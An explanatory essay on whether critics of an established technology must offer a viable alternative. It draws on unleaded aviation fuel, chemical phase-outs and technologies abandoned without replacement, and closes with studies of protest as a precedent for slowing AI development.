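Aircraft owners keep their engines for decades and run them near full power for much longer than drivers do. Severe knock can destroy an engine within minutes, and the pilot can't pull over. The standard leaded fuel, 100LL ("100 octane, low lead"), gives high-performance engines the margin they need against knock. By a common industry estimate, these engines power about 30% of the fleet but burn about 70% of the fuel, so the lower-octane unleaded fuels that suit the other aircraft can replace only the remaining 30% or so.

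The market is also tiny. According to the FAA, about 175,000 active aircraft burned some 180 million gallons of leaded fuel in 2023, while American motorists use about twice that much petrol in a day. An industry research council nonetheless evaluated 279 experimental fuels as possible replacements and tested nearly 80 blends in engines. In 2014 the FAA began its own testing programme, the Piston Aviation Fuels Initiative, but the programme found no unleaded fuel that met both the 100LL specification and every engine's requirements.

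The FAA's conclusion that a drop-in replacement for 100LL is "not feasible" follows partly from the definition of "drop-in." A drop-in fuel meets the existing specification, so pilots can use it without any new approval. The specification for 100LL includes lead, so no unleaded fuel can meet it. The conclusion is correct, but it leaves open whether some other fuel could safely power the same aircraft.

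Three companies or partnerships are trying to supply an unleaded alternative to leaded aviation gasoline. *FAA Expands Approval List For Swift Fuels' 100R Unleaded Avgas* (Walsh, 2026) reported that in July the FAA added more than 1,200 engine models and 1,600 airframes to the approval for 100R.

| Fuel and developer | FAA approval in mid-2026 | Specification | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| G100UL (GAMI) | All certified spark-ignition piston engines and nearly all aeroplanes, but no helicopters | The company's own | Four airports |
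| 100R (Swift Fuels) | Many engines and airframes, with wider approval pending | Industry consensus | Several flight schools |
| UL100 (LyondellBasell and VP Racing) | None yet, expected in spring 2027 | Industry consensus, for testing only | Test batches |

GAMI chose a route that didn't require an industry consensus specification, which is one that engine makers, fuel distributors and other experts have reviewed together. Each developer supports or seeks approval for mixing its fuel with 100LL in an aircraft's tank, but none supports mixing it with a rival unleaded fuel. A pilot who fills up with unleaded fuel in one state might therefore be unable to top up in the next.

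Reports of damage have made owners more cautious. In June 2024 the aircraft manufacturer Cirrus warned that G100UL appeared to degrade the sealant in fuel tanks. Later that year a Californian mechanic reported that it damaged paint and made rubber seals swell, and GAMI recommended seals made of other materials. The pilots' association AOPA ran one engine of a twin-engined Beechcraft Baron on G100UL and the other on leaded fuel for 200 hours. AOPA's *California judge appears reluctant to force unleaded fuel* notes that small leaks appeared on both sides of the aircraft, with more on the G100UL side, and that the association couldn't establish the cause. A test on one old aircraft can't show whether G100UL causes leaks in general, and the FAA says that investigators struggle to separate the effect of a fuel from that of ageing materials or poor preparation.

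### A court decides what "available" means

These doubts became a legal question in California. The Center for Environmental Health, a campaign group, sued fuel sellers over airborne lead in 2011. Under a 2014 settlement, the sellers agreed to stock the lowest-lead approved fuel that was "commercially available" to them, and the Center accepted the burden of proving availability. In January 2025, the Center asked the court to make 17 companies sell G100UL.

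The Center for Environmental Health's *Reply Brief on behalf of CEH* (2025) called the companies' response "an unprecedented industry attack on an approved fuel". Hogan Lovells' *Settling Defendants' Opposition to Motion to Enforce and Modify Consent Judgment* (2025), filed for the sellers, argued that no unleaded fuel was commercially available in the sense the parties had agreed on, and that an order would ban leaded fuel almost immediately.

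The judge refused the request that May. The Alameda County Superior Court's *Order Denying Motion of CEH to Enforce and Modify Consent Judgment* reaches that result in four steps:

1. The settlement's definition of "commercially available" is circular, since it contains the same phrase, so the court has to interpret it.
2. "Approved for aviation use" means approved for every type of aircraft in the fleet.
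3. "Commercially available" requires likely demand, and demand requires a general consensus in the industry that the fuel is safe, compatible and effective.
4. Piper, Cirrus, Textron, two leading engine makers and several helicopter manufacturers oppose G100UL, so there is no such consensus.

The judge treated manufacturers' unanswered concerns about G100UL as enough to show that it was unavailable, without finding that it had damaged any aircraft. This reading gives established firms great power, because their doubts about a substitute count as proof that it is unavailable. The Center objected that the manufacturers might have financial motives, and the judge answered that both sides might have them. GAMI had also weakened its case by refusing to share test data without a confidentiality agreement.

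There were also practical obstacles. Helicopters make up only about 1.5% of the fleet, but police and emergency crews use them, and many of the airports had a single tank for this kind of fuel. A second tank would cost $300,000 to $900,000. The judge called the health hazard "undisputed and disturbing" but described the request as premature, and left the Center free to try again.

### Dates that may move

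Congress has also protected leaded fuel until a replacement is ready. Under a 2024 law, federally funded airports that sold 100LL in 2022 must keep it on sale until the end of 2030, or until they have an unleaded fuel that the FAA has authorised for "nearly all" piston aircraft and that meets an acceptable standard. An airport that stops early risks a fine of up to $5,000 a day. In March 2025 the FAA found that Santa Clara County had unlawfully prohibited leaded fuel sales at its two airports, as *The Rush to Discontinue the Use of Leaded Aviation Fuel* recounts.

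The law protects pilots from being stranded, but it also keeps the market for unleaded fuel small. The FAA acknowledges that owners have little reason to modify an aircraft for a fuel they may not be able to find, and airports have little reason to stock a fuel that few people buy. The agency has concluded that ending the use of leaded fuel will require federal regulation. It expects to start writing the rules during a trial period that runs until mid-to-late 2028, leaving perhaps two years after that for most of the country to change over.

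The 2030 date is flexible. Congress told the FAA to plan for it "to the extent practicable", and AVweb's *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* reports that the agency has set no firm start date for the national changeover. Its deputy administrator, Chris Rocheleau, called the goal "aggressive" and said the FAA would not enforce an arbitrary date without making sure the new fuel was safe. California's ban on sales of leaded avgas, from 1 January 2031, is firmer. The only company that supplies tetraethyl lead to the American market could also force the change, since it has said it will eventually stop.

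Since 1 May 2025, companies in the European Union have needed an authorisation to blend tetraethyl lead into fuel, unless they applied in time and are still waiting for a decision. This requirement sets no date by which pilots must stop using leaded fuel.

### Proving a critical use

Other laws put the burden on those who want to keep using the harmful product. Methyl bromide is a gas that growers injected into soil before planting strawberries or tomatoes, to kill fungi, weeds and worms. It also destroys ozone, so the Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to stop most uses by 2005. A 1997 decision allowed exemptions for "critical uses", which work as follows:

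1. Growers apply to their government. They must show that losing the gas would significantly disrupt the market, and that no technically and economically feasible alternative suits their crop and conditions.
2. The government decides whether to put the use forward. It must show that users are limiting emissions, that existing stocks are insufficient, and that research on alternatives is under way.
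3. An international committee of experts examines the case and recommends an amount.
4. The treaty's members approve, reduce or reject it, usually for one year at a time.

The United States obtained exemptions for about 9,550 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2005, or 37% of what it had used in 1991. Critics reasonably questioned whether this was a phase-out. But growers had to justify the exemption again every year, and by 2016 it had fallen to about 235 tonnes, less than 1% of the 1991 level. Californian strawberry growers were among the last to give up the gas. Some of the alternatives they were told to use were other fumigants, and some farms could not use one of these because the state limited how much could be applied in each district.

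Countries can also use methyl bromide to fumigate traded goods against pests, and the treaty exempts this use without an annual review of alternatives. World consumption for this purpose stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year through the 2010s, whereas the use that did face a yearly review almost disappeared. The two uses are not strictly comparable, because some importing countries insist on the gas.

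### DDT against malaria

The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting toxic chemicals, lets a country spray the insecticide DDT against mosquitoes and other carriers of disease when "locally safe, effective and affordable alternatives" are not available to it. The country must notify the treaty's secretariat, follow World Health Organization guidance and report on its use every three years. Members jointly review whether the world still needs DDT, but no committee has to approve each country's claim that it lacks alternatives.

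South Africa's experience supports this leniency. In 1996 the country replaced DDT with pyrethroids, another class of insecticide. A mosquito species that could survive pyrethroids then returned, and malaria cases rose from roughly 10,000 a year in the mid-1990s to more than 60,000 in 2000. Cases fell sharply after the country brought DDT back. It also introduced a better malaria drug at about that time, so the fall wasn't due to DDT alone, but pyrethroids had clearly stopped working against that mosquito. A judgement made in 1996 that pyrethroids were a viable alternative would have been out of date by 2000.

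The arrangement's weakness is that it has no end date. In 2009 the UN Environment Programme and the World Health Organization announced a goal of ending DDT use by the early 2020s. India, the last producer, was still making it at the start of that decade.

### Authorisation under REACH

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, puts the burden of proof on companies. Regulators place a substance of very high concern on a list and set a "sunset date", after which nobody may use it without an authorisation. A company that can't show it adequately controls the risk may receive an authorisation under Article 60(4) only if it shows that the social and economic benefits of the use outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative substance or technology exists. Two expert committees give opinions, the European Commission decides, and every authorisation has a review date.

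Regulators judge an alternative's suitability partly by whether it would reduce overall risk and be technically and economically feasible for the applicant. The feasibility criterion helps a firm whose factory would be expensive to convert, even if its competitors have already switched. Makers of alternatives may also not know that they should object.

Sweden tested these rules in a case about lead chromate pigments, which give paint a durable yellow or red. In 2016 the Commission had authorised DCC Maastricht to sell them, on condition that customers used them only where they needed that level of performance. Swedish officials pointed out that firms in their country had managed without the pigments for years. The EU's General Court annulled the authorisation in 2019. It reasoned that the Commission would not have needed the condition if it had been sure there were no alternatives, and that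 an applicant who leaves such doubts has not met the burden of proof. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2021.

When an alternative works for most firms but not for the applicant, the Commission may still authorise the use, but the applicant must submit a plan with a timetable for switching. A firm can therefore get more time by showing that its own conversion is difficult, without having to claim that no firm has an alternative.

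### Whether the use is needed at all

In most of the tests so far, the need is taken for granted and the question is whether something else can meet it. Under the idea of "essential use", the need itself must also be justified. Members of the Montreal Protocol adopted a version in 1992, when they allowed continued use of ozone-depleting substances only where it was necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and had no feasible and acceptable alternative. Asthma inhalers that contained these substances qualified for years.

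In 2019 the environmental chemist Ian Cousins and colleagues applied this to PFAS, a family of thousands of very persistent fluorine compounds that repel water and grease. Their paper, *The concept of essential use for determining when uses of PFASs can be phased out*, sorted uses into three categories:

- **Non-essential.** The use is convenient but society could do without it, as with ski wax or water-repellent surf shorts.
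- **Substitutable.** The function matters, but alternatives can provide it, as with many firefighting foams.
- **Essential.** The function is necessary for health, safety or a similarly important purpose, and nobody has yet established an alternative, as with some medical devices and protective clothing.

A regulator can end a non-essential use without finding a substitute, because people can do without it. An essential use can also become non-essential, and Cousins and colleagues wanted regulators to keep up the pressure to find alternatives. But people disagree about what society needs. Someone who doesn't race can easily call ski wax non-essential, and a waterproof jacket may be a fashion item in town but safety equipment on a mountain.

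In April 2024, the European Commission published criteria under which an alternative is acceptable if it is safer and performs well enough for society, even if it performs less well than the original. This standard is easier to meet than one based on what an applicant finds feasible. But the criteria are guidance and have no legal force until lawmakers write them into particular rules.

The broad PFAS restriction that five European countries proposed in 2023 depends more on the state of the alternatives. It would ban most uses after 18 months and give others an extra five or twelve years, depending on how far replacements have developed. The EU's chemicals agency planned for its committees to finish their opinions in 2026. Minnesota has already put a similar idea into law. From 2032, the state will ban products with intentionally added PFAS unless it finds the use "currently unavoidable".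 An earlier ban on PFAS in cookware, cosmetics and several other products allows no such exception.

### When substitutes count against a ban

A regulator can also lose because it has not studied the substitutes enough. In 1989, after a decade of work, the EPA ordered manufacturers to phase out nearly all asbestos products in the United States over several years. Asbestos fibres cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The agency believed that replacements existed or would soon exist for most uses.

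Industry groups sued, and a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). At the time, the Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" rule that gave adequate protection. The court held that the agency therefore had to consider milder measures, such as labels or exposure limits, and show why each was inadequate before it imposed a ban. The EPA had instead mainly compared a ban with doing nothing.

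The court also criticised the EPA for failing to assess the dangers of the substitutes. Brakes without asbestos might stop cars less well, and some replacement materials might cause cancer. Without examining these risks, the EPA couldn't claim that its rule would make people safer. The court also noted that banning asbestos pipe would save three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or about $43 million to $76 million per life.

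The worry about brakes was legitimate, since a substitute that causes crashes would not be safer than asbestos. But the ruling required the EPA to prove, for every use of asbestos, the safety of substitutes that companies would choose and sell. The agency did not attempt another such ban until Congress amended the law in 2016. The amendment removed the "least burdensome" requirement. The EPA must now consider, as far as practicable, whether feasible and safer alternatives will be reasonably available when a ban takes effect. It may also exempt a critical use for a limited time if no such alternative exists.

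In March 2024 the EPA used the amended law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. Eight chlorine plants used it in diaphragms that separate chemicals during production. The rule gave them at least five years to convert, and up to twelve for a company with several plants. Most asbestos sheet gaskets had a deadline of May 2026. Industry groups challenged the rule as too strict, and campaigners for asbestos victims as too weak. The EPA said in June 2025 that it would reconsider the rule but dropped that plan in July. The case continued in the appeals court that had overturned the 1989 ban.

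The chlorine plants can switch to membranes, which many competitors already use, so the dispute is mostly about cost and time. But the membranes contain PFAS, so a company that stops using asbestos may need an exemption under a different law.

### "No ban without a solution"

The FNSEA, France's largest farmers' union, sums up its demand for alternatives in the slogan "no ban without a solution", which several governments have adopted. The main dispute in 2025 was over acetamiprid, one of the neonicotinoid insecticides that France banned in 2018 because of their danger to bees. French hazelnut growers can't spray it, although Italian growers can, because the EU has approved it until 2033.

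Hazelnut growers have few effective products against the weevil whose larvae eat the nut from inside or the invasive stink bug that spoils the kernel. In 2020, after the ban, aphids spread a virus that cut French sugar beet yields by nearly 30%. A ban in one country can also move production abroad, so that shoppers still eat nuts treated with the same insecticide.

Critics reply that the slogan rewards a sector for not looking for alternatives, since it keeps its cheapest pesticide as long as it finds no replacement. They can point to a 2018 review by ANSES, the French food and environmental safety agency, which found at least one alternative for all but six of about 130 uses of neonicotinoids. However, many of these alternatives were other insecticides, and a listed alternative may cost more or work less well in a bad year. Beet growers did look for alternatives once they were under pressure.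 When parliament temporarily let them use neonicotinoids again in 2020, the state and the industry also set up a research programme of about €20 million, which worked on virus-tolerant varieties and other controls.

In July 2025 parliament passed a law, named after the senator Laurent Duplomb, that would have let the government grant exemptions for acetamiprid where alternatives were absent or clearly inadequate and the sector had a research plan. More than two million people signed a petition against the law. On 7 August the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, struck out the exemption because it violated the Environmental Charter, which is part of the constitution.

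The Council did not forbid all such exemptions. In 2020 it had accepted the one for beet, which allowed only coated seeds and expired in 2023. The 2025 version named no crops, had no end date and also allowed spraying. In early 2026 Duplomb introduced another bill, for a short list of crops. The Council's reasoning has thus encouraged supporters of the insecticide to specify who lacks an alternative and for how long.

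### How the test decides the answer

The same evidence about an alternative can keep a technology in use or end its use, depending on who has the burden of proof. Suppose an official thinks there is a 60% chance that a substitute will work, and the law requires whoever has the burden to show that their claim is at least 75% likely. If critics must prove that the substitute works, they fail and the technology stays. If the owner must prove that it won't work, the owner also fails, because the official thinks that is only 40% likely, and the technology goes. The burden matters most when the law demands strong proof or when one side has most of the data.

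G100UL failed in California partly because the Center had to prove its case with information that GAMI and the aircraft manufacturers controlled. Under a rule like Article 60(4), the sellers of leaded fuel would have had to prove G100UL unsuitable, and unresolved doubts about sealants and paint would have counted against them. The change might then have been quicker, but it might also have been dangerous. Shifting the burden of proof changes which mistakes are more likely, so it makes sense to ask whether a wrong decision can be reversed and who would be hurt by it.

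How the need is defined matters just as much. If a substitute must serve every user, one difficult use can keep the old technology in place even where it would be easy to replace. Helicopters, for example, helped keep leaded fuel in use for ordinary aeroplanes. Methyl bromide use fell faster because officials judged it crop by crop. But uses can't always be separated. An airport with one tank has to choose a single fuel for everyone who lands there.

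With a deadline, users need to be able to switch by a given date rather than today, and the deadline can also change who has to act. For leaded aviation fuel, that change will come at the end of 2030, when the federal duty to keep selling it expires outside Alaska, whether or not the industry has approved a replacement. After that, an airport that wants to stop selling leaded fuel won't have to wait for a substitute that suits nearly every aircraft.

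## Technologies stopped without a replacement

To show that criticism can succeed without an alternative, a case must involve a technology that was already established when critics attacked it and whose users had nothing viable to turn to. People often cite technologies that governments or voters gave up with no new product ready to take over, but the best-known of these cases tend to fail one condition or the other.

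### The American supersonic airliner

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the federal government to developing a supersonic transport, or SST, an airliner that would fly faster than sound and compete with the Anglo-French Concorde. Such an aircraft makes a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a loud bang, called a sonic boom, in a strip tens of miles wide along its whole supersonic route. *The Supersonic Transport*, a case history written in the 1970s, shows that officials knew about the boom from the start. Kennedy's proposal limited it to 1.5 pounds per square foot of extra pressure at cruising speed, and compared a boom of 2.5 pounds to nearby thunder. But as Boeing tried to make the aircraft profitable, it grew to more than twice its planned weight, and the expected boom rose to 2 pounds in cruise and 3.5 during acceleration.

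In 1964 the FAA subjected Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for five months, averaging 1.3 pounds per square foot. More than 15,000 people complained, and only 73% of the residents polled at the end thought they could learn to live with the noise.

The physicist William Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 and ran it in his spare time. He had no quieter aircraft to propose. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* reports that he compared the supersonic transport (SST) to a skunk, saying that the only way to get rid of the smell is to get rid of the animal. Other critics attacked the cost, the noise at airports and the possible damage to the upper atmosphere. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had led a confidential review for President Nixon, testified that one SST would make as much noise at an airport as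 50 jumbo jets taking off at once.

The House of Representatives approved funds for the supersonic transport (SST) project by 176 votes to 172 in 1970, but the Senate rejected them that December. Both houses ended the project in March 1971, after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars. The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971) reported that in May the Senate rejected an attempt to revive it, 58 to 37.

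Passengers lost the prospect of faster flights but kept the subsonic jets they already used, which burned about half as much fuel per seat-mile. Boeing's workers lost more. The company immediately laid off 7,500 of them, according to HistoryLink, an online encyclopedia of Washington State history.

The SST was also a poor investment. The Stanford Research Institute had found "no economic justification" for it before Kennedy proposed it, and according to the case history, Congress withdrew support mainly because it had more urgent uses for the money. Still, the critics probably affected the timing. Officials received damning reviews in early 1969, yet Congress funded the project by a wide margin later that year. In 1970, however, the SST became an election issue.

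In 1973 the FAA also banned civil supersonic flight over land, which largely confined Concorde to ocean routes until it retired in 2003. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposes to replace that ban with a sonic boom limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot at ground level, less than a tenth of the Oklahoma City average. The public comment period closed on 17 August, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The proposal would allow quieter supersonic aircraft to fly over land, an option Shurcliff had not asked for.

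### Digging with nuclear explosives

The US Atomic Energy Commission announced Project Plowshare in June 1958. It hoped to use nuclear explosives to dig canals and harbours and cut routes for roads and railways, according to NNSS (2023), which runs the former Nevada test site. An official summary, *Plowshare Program*, reports 27 explosions between December 1961 and May 1973.

An early plan by the US Atomic Energy Commission was to blast a harbour out of the coast at Cape Thompson, Alaska, with nuclear explosives. Inupiat villagers from nearby Point Hope opposed it, and some of the biologists the commission had paid to study the area warned that fallout would pass from lichen to caribou and then to the people who ate the caribou. The commission shelved the plan in 1962.

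The end of nuclear excavation had very little effect on users because nobody had come to depend on it. Engineers went on digging with machines and ordinary explosives. Gas companies gave up a more promising use of nuclear explosives. A 1967 explosion called Gasbuggy increased a New Mexico field's gas production six to eight times, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program*, but the gas was slightly radioactive and hard to sell. The companies kept drilling in the usual way.

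Livermore, which designed many of the explosives, attributes the programme's end to environmental concerns and opposition to nuclear energy and nuclear devices. *Summary of U. S. PNE experience* gives grounds for attributing it to the programme's own weaknesses. The gas method worked but might never have been profitable, and nobody had shown that large-scale excavation was feasible. Comparison with the Soviet Union suggests that the critics had some influence. Soviet engineers carried out more than 120 explosions of this kind and stopped only in 1988, and villagers and biologists there had much less freedom to object. But Soviet planners also cared less about profit.

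### The test ban that moved the tests

Plowshare also had a legal problem. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground explosions only if no radioactive debris crossed the borders of the country conducting them, and Physics Today notes that this put Plowshare at risk.

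The treaty was aimed mainly at weapons testing. Critics had attacked fallout since 1954, when an American test contaminated Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The chemist Linus Pauling collected thousands of scientists' signatures calling for an international agreement to stop testing. In St Louis, volunteers gathered baby teeth, in which researchers found rising amounts of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions.

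The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty gave critics a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, but weapons designers lost little because they could already test underground. The United States had carried out a fully contained underground test in 1957, and both superpowers conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. Negotiators left underground testing out of the ban largely because they could not agree on inspections to catch cheating. France and China did not sign, and they kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

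The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which allowed nuclear testing to continue underground, gave people who objected to fallout most of what they wanted but gave those who objected to the weapons very little. Opponents of the weapons also lost the use of an argument that had moved the public, since parents no longer had to worry about fallout in their children's teeth. The treaty is therefore evidence that a substitute helps criticism succeed, but also that it can limit what critics win.

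### Austria's unused reactor

Austria finished building its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, in 1978. Opponents demanded that it never start, citing the risk of earthquakes and the lack of an agreed place for the waste. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, supported the plant and called a referendum he expected to win. On 5 November 1978, 50.5% of voters rejected the plant, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of more than three million. Parliament banned nuclear power a few weeks later.

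Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his political opponents a reason to vote no regardless of what they thought of reactors. With a margin that small, his remark, the protests, or almost any other factor could have decided the result.

Austria gave up a nuclear station that could have supplied roughly a tenth of its electricity. It could manage without the station because hydropower already supplied more than half of its electricity, and the utilities later built a coal-fired station nearby that used the power lines intended for the reactor.

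The case also shows that investment alone does not entrench a technology. The owners had spent billions of schillings on the plant and kept it in working order until 1985 in the hope of another vote. But no factory or household had ever drawn power from it, so rejecting it interrupted nobody's electricity supply. If the vote had come ten years after the reactor started, voters would have had to consider how to replace its power immediately.

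### Germany's nuclear exit

German voters and politicians did have to consider that, because nuclear power supplied about 22% of the country's electricity in 2010. Protesters had demanded an end to it since the 1970s, and the Green party grew partly out of their movement. A government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law in 2002 to phase it out gradually. In 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives, which was expected to earn their owners an estimated €73 billion in extra profit.

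German Chancellor Angela Merkel reversed course on nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011. Critics had organised for decades but did not get what Kingdon would call a policy window until the accident. Large protests followed it, and the Greens were gaining in state elections. Eight of Germany's 17 reactors closed that year. The last three closed on 15 April 2023, a few months later than planned because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

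People still disagree about what replaced Germany's nuclear power. Supporters of the exit point out that between 2010 and 2023, renewable generation rose by more than nuclear generation fell, while coal generation roughly halved. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) used hourly data from power plants to estimate what would have happened without the closures that followed Fukushima. It found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost power, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution.

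Invented numbers show how both accounts can be correct. Suppose a country always uses 400 units of electricity.

| | Nuclear | Renewables | Coal |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Later, with the reactors closed | 0 | 250 | 150 |
| Later, if the reactors had stayed open | 100 | 250 | 50 |

Renewables grew by 150, more than enough to cover the lost 100, and coal use fell by 50. Yet the country burned 100 more units of coal than it would have with its reactors running. The bottom row shows what the closures caused only if renewables would have grown just as fast without them. Some supporters of the exit deny that they would have. The government that first legislated for the phase-out had also passed the law that guaranteed prices for renewable power, and these supporters argue that abundant nuclear power would have weakened the case for building so much wind and solar.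 Nobody can observe what would have happened, but the effect would have to be large to cancel out all the extra coal.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Genetically modified (GM) crops reached European shops in 1996, the year the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably killed people. The disease was unrelated to genetic modification, but it made shoppers trust official assurances about food less. Campaigners demanded labels, then a halt. British opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 51% between 1996 and 1999, and Greek opposition from 51% to 81%. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products. In June 1999 several governments said they would block new approvals, and the European Union granted none until 2004.

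European farmers lost access to GM maize that resisted insects and GM crops that tolerated weedkiller. They used conventional seed instead, which had always been on sale. Shoppers missed out on slightly lower prices for some products. Livestock farmers lost almost nothing, because Europe kept importing GM soya as animal feed. In 2018, Europe grew about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

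The critics were well organised and had allies in government, including Green parties in France and Germany, and European rules let a few countries delay a decision for all of them. Their success does not show that they were right about safety. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no sign that foods from GM crops were riskier to eat than other foods.

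### What the cases have in common

| Technology | Was it established when critics won? | What users fell back on |
|---|---|---|
| US supersonic airliner | No, not even a prototype had flown | Subsonic jets |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | No, still experimental | Machines, ordinary explosives and drilling |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Yes | Underground tests |
| Zwentendorf reactor | No, complete but never started | Hydropower and coal |
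| GM crops in Europe | Barely | Conventional seed |
| German nuclear power | Yes | Coal, gas, renewables and imports |

None of these cases refutes the claim that critics of an established technology succeed only when a viable alternative exists. In each case, either users already had another way to do the job, or the technology wasn't yet established and few people needed one. The Montreal Protocol is better evidence against the claim, because it was signed before refrigerator makers had a viable substitute for CFCs.

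These cases count against the demand that critics supply something better. Shurcliff and the European campaigners did not need to develop alternatives, because subsonic jets and conventional maize already existed. Such alternatives were often worse in some way that mattered to users. Something similar happens when an agency withdraws an algorithm and goes back to human judgement.

Having a fallback doesn't explain why the critics won, because critics elsewhere had one too and lost. British and French critics of Concorde could point to the same subsonic jets, and Shurcliff's league paid for about a third of the British campaign, but Concorde was built. American farmers could buy conventional seed as easily as European farmers could, yet they planted GM crops on a vast scale. France expanded nuclear power through years of protest. A fallback made it easier to reject a technology, but whether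 a country did so depended more on elections, support and opposition from industry, and events such as Fukushima.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Many of these technologies were new, which fits an argument David Collingridge made in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology early on, but they can't yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

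Because of this dilemma, an early critic doesn't need much of an alternative, since people still have the old technology, but has little evidence of harm. In 1970 Russell Train, the US government's chief environmental adviser, warned that a fleet of 500 supersonic aircraft could damage the ozone layer, mainly through water vapour. A few years later, scientists thought that water vapour probably mattered less and nitrogen oxides more. A late critic has more evidence of harm but has to explain what millions of users will do instead.

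Defenders of a new technology can use the same lack of evidence to argue for continuing it. In *Statement by Secretary of Transportation John A. Volpe*, Volpe (1971) said that without two experimental aircraft, the country would lose the chance to test whether the SST was feasible technically, environmentally and economically. He was right that a prototype would have answered questions that critics could only argue about. But building it would also have given Boeing and its suppliers two more years of contracts, which they would have had an interest in defending.

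Collingridge recommended making decisions that people could correct later, which meant keeping technologies flexible and avoiding dependence on any one of them. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. An invented example shows why his approach can be worthwhile. Suppose a new technology has a one-in-five chance of proving so harmful that it must be stopped. Stopping it now costs 30, mostly in lost benefits. Stopping it later costs 100, or 40 if users have spent 5 on keeping a fallback in working order.

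| Policy | Average cost if the chance of serious harm is 20% | Average cost if it is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 30 | 30 |
| Wait, and stop later if necessary | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 |
| Keep a fallback, and stop later if necessary | 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 13 | 5 + 0.4 × 40 = 21 |

Keeping a fallback has the lowest total in both columns, and a critic can ask for it without proving that the technology is harmful. The totals leave out harm done during the wait, so stopping early may be better if that harm is large or permanent, even when the evidence is weak.

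### Reviews of many cases

In a 2023 review of protest and technological restraint, Charlie Harrison looked for precedents for slowing AI development. Harrison chose technologies with strong commercial or geopolitical backing and estimated how much protest had raised the chance of each outcome. Here "protest" includes open letters and other public advocacy.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
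|---|---|
| Specific cuts in British emissions after the 2019 climate protests | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of the SCoPEx geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| European halt to new GM crops | 30–50 |
| President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of the SPICE geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| German nuclear exit | 10–30 |
| Bans on CFCs within countries in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
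| Later nuclear arms treaties | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden ending its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |

Harrison calls these case studies shallow, with most taking two to four hours of research, and discloses having taken part in AI protests. The figure for GM crops is based on more research, since a companion study of that case took 70 to 80 hours and included a survey of six historians. Harrison left out the SST and Plowshare because costs and technical problems may have mattered more than protest.

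One of several objections from readers was that the original method subtracted the chance of success without protest from 100%, as if protest had made success certain. If the chance was 50% without protest and 60% with it, the true effect is 10 percentage points, but the original method gives 50. Harrison accepted the correction and redefined the estimates as the difference between the two chances. This fixes the definition, but both chances are still guesses about a history that happened only once, so the figures are best read as one careful person's rough ranking.

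Another reader noted that most of these technologies were already in use before anyone restricted them, whereas restricting very advanced AI after people start to use it might be too late. On that view, the geoengineering experiments are the closest match to advanced AI. SCoPEx was a Harvard project to study how reflective particles in the upper atmosphere might cool the Earth. Indigenous Saami representatives and Swedish environmental groups objected to a test flight, even though it would not have released particles, and the flight never took place.

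AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has a similar collection. It defines what it calls resisted technological temptations in AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* as cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated:

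- **Geoengineering**, with a potential value of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
- **Nuclear power**, where the countries that held back gave up $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- **Vaccine challenge trials**, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. The group estimates that using them against COVID-19 could have saved 100,000 to a million lives.

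GM crops, CFCs and nuclear explosions in construction are on a longer list of plausible cases that the group has not studied.

In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa draws lessons from the three investigated cases. Scientists have unusual influence while a field is small. Regulators get the blame when something they approve goes wrong but little credit when it goes well, so they lean towards refusal. Blocking a technology's use also slows its improvement. Early critics can help create the lack of evidence they cite. For example, opponents of geoengineering experiments object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but researchers can't show that without experiments.

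Korzekwa mainly doubts that anyone in the three cases was strongly tempted to go ahead. Nuclear power's benefits include cleaner air, which a power company can't charge for, and a vaccine maker may earn little extra by finishing two months sooner. So society may have given up far more than any company or government would have gained by going ahead. Korzekwa expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily, which would make AI harder to stop than these cases suggest.

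## Substitutes that keep or move the harm

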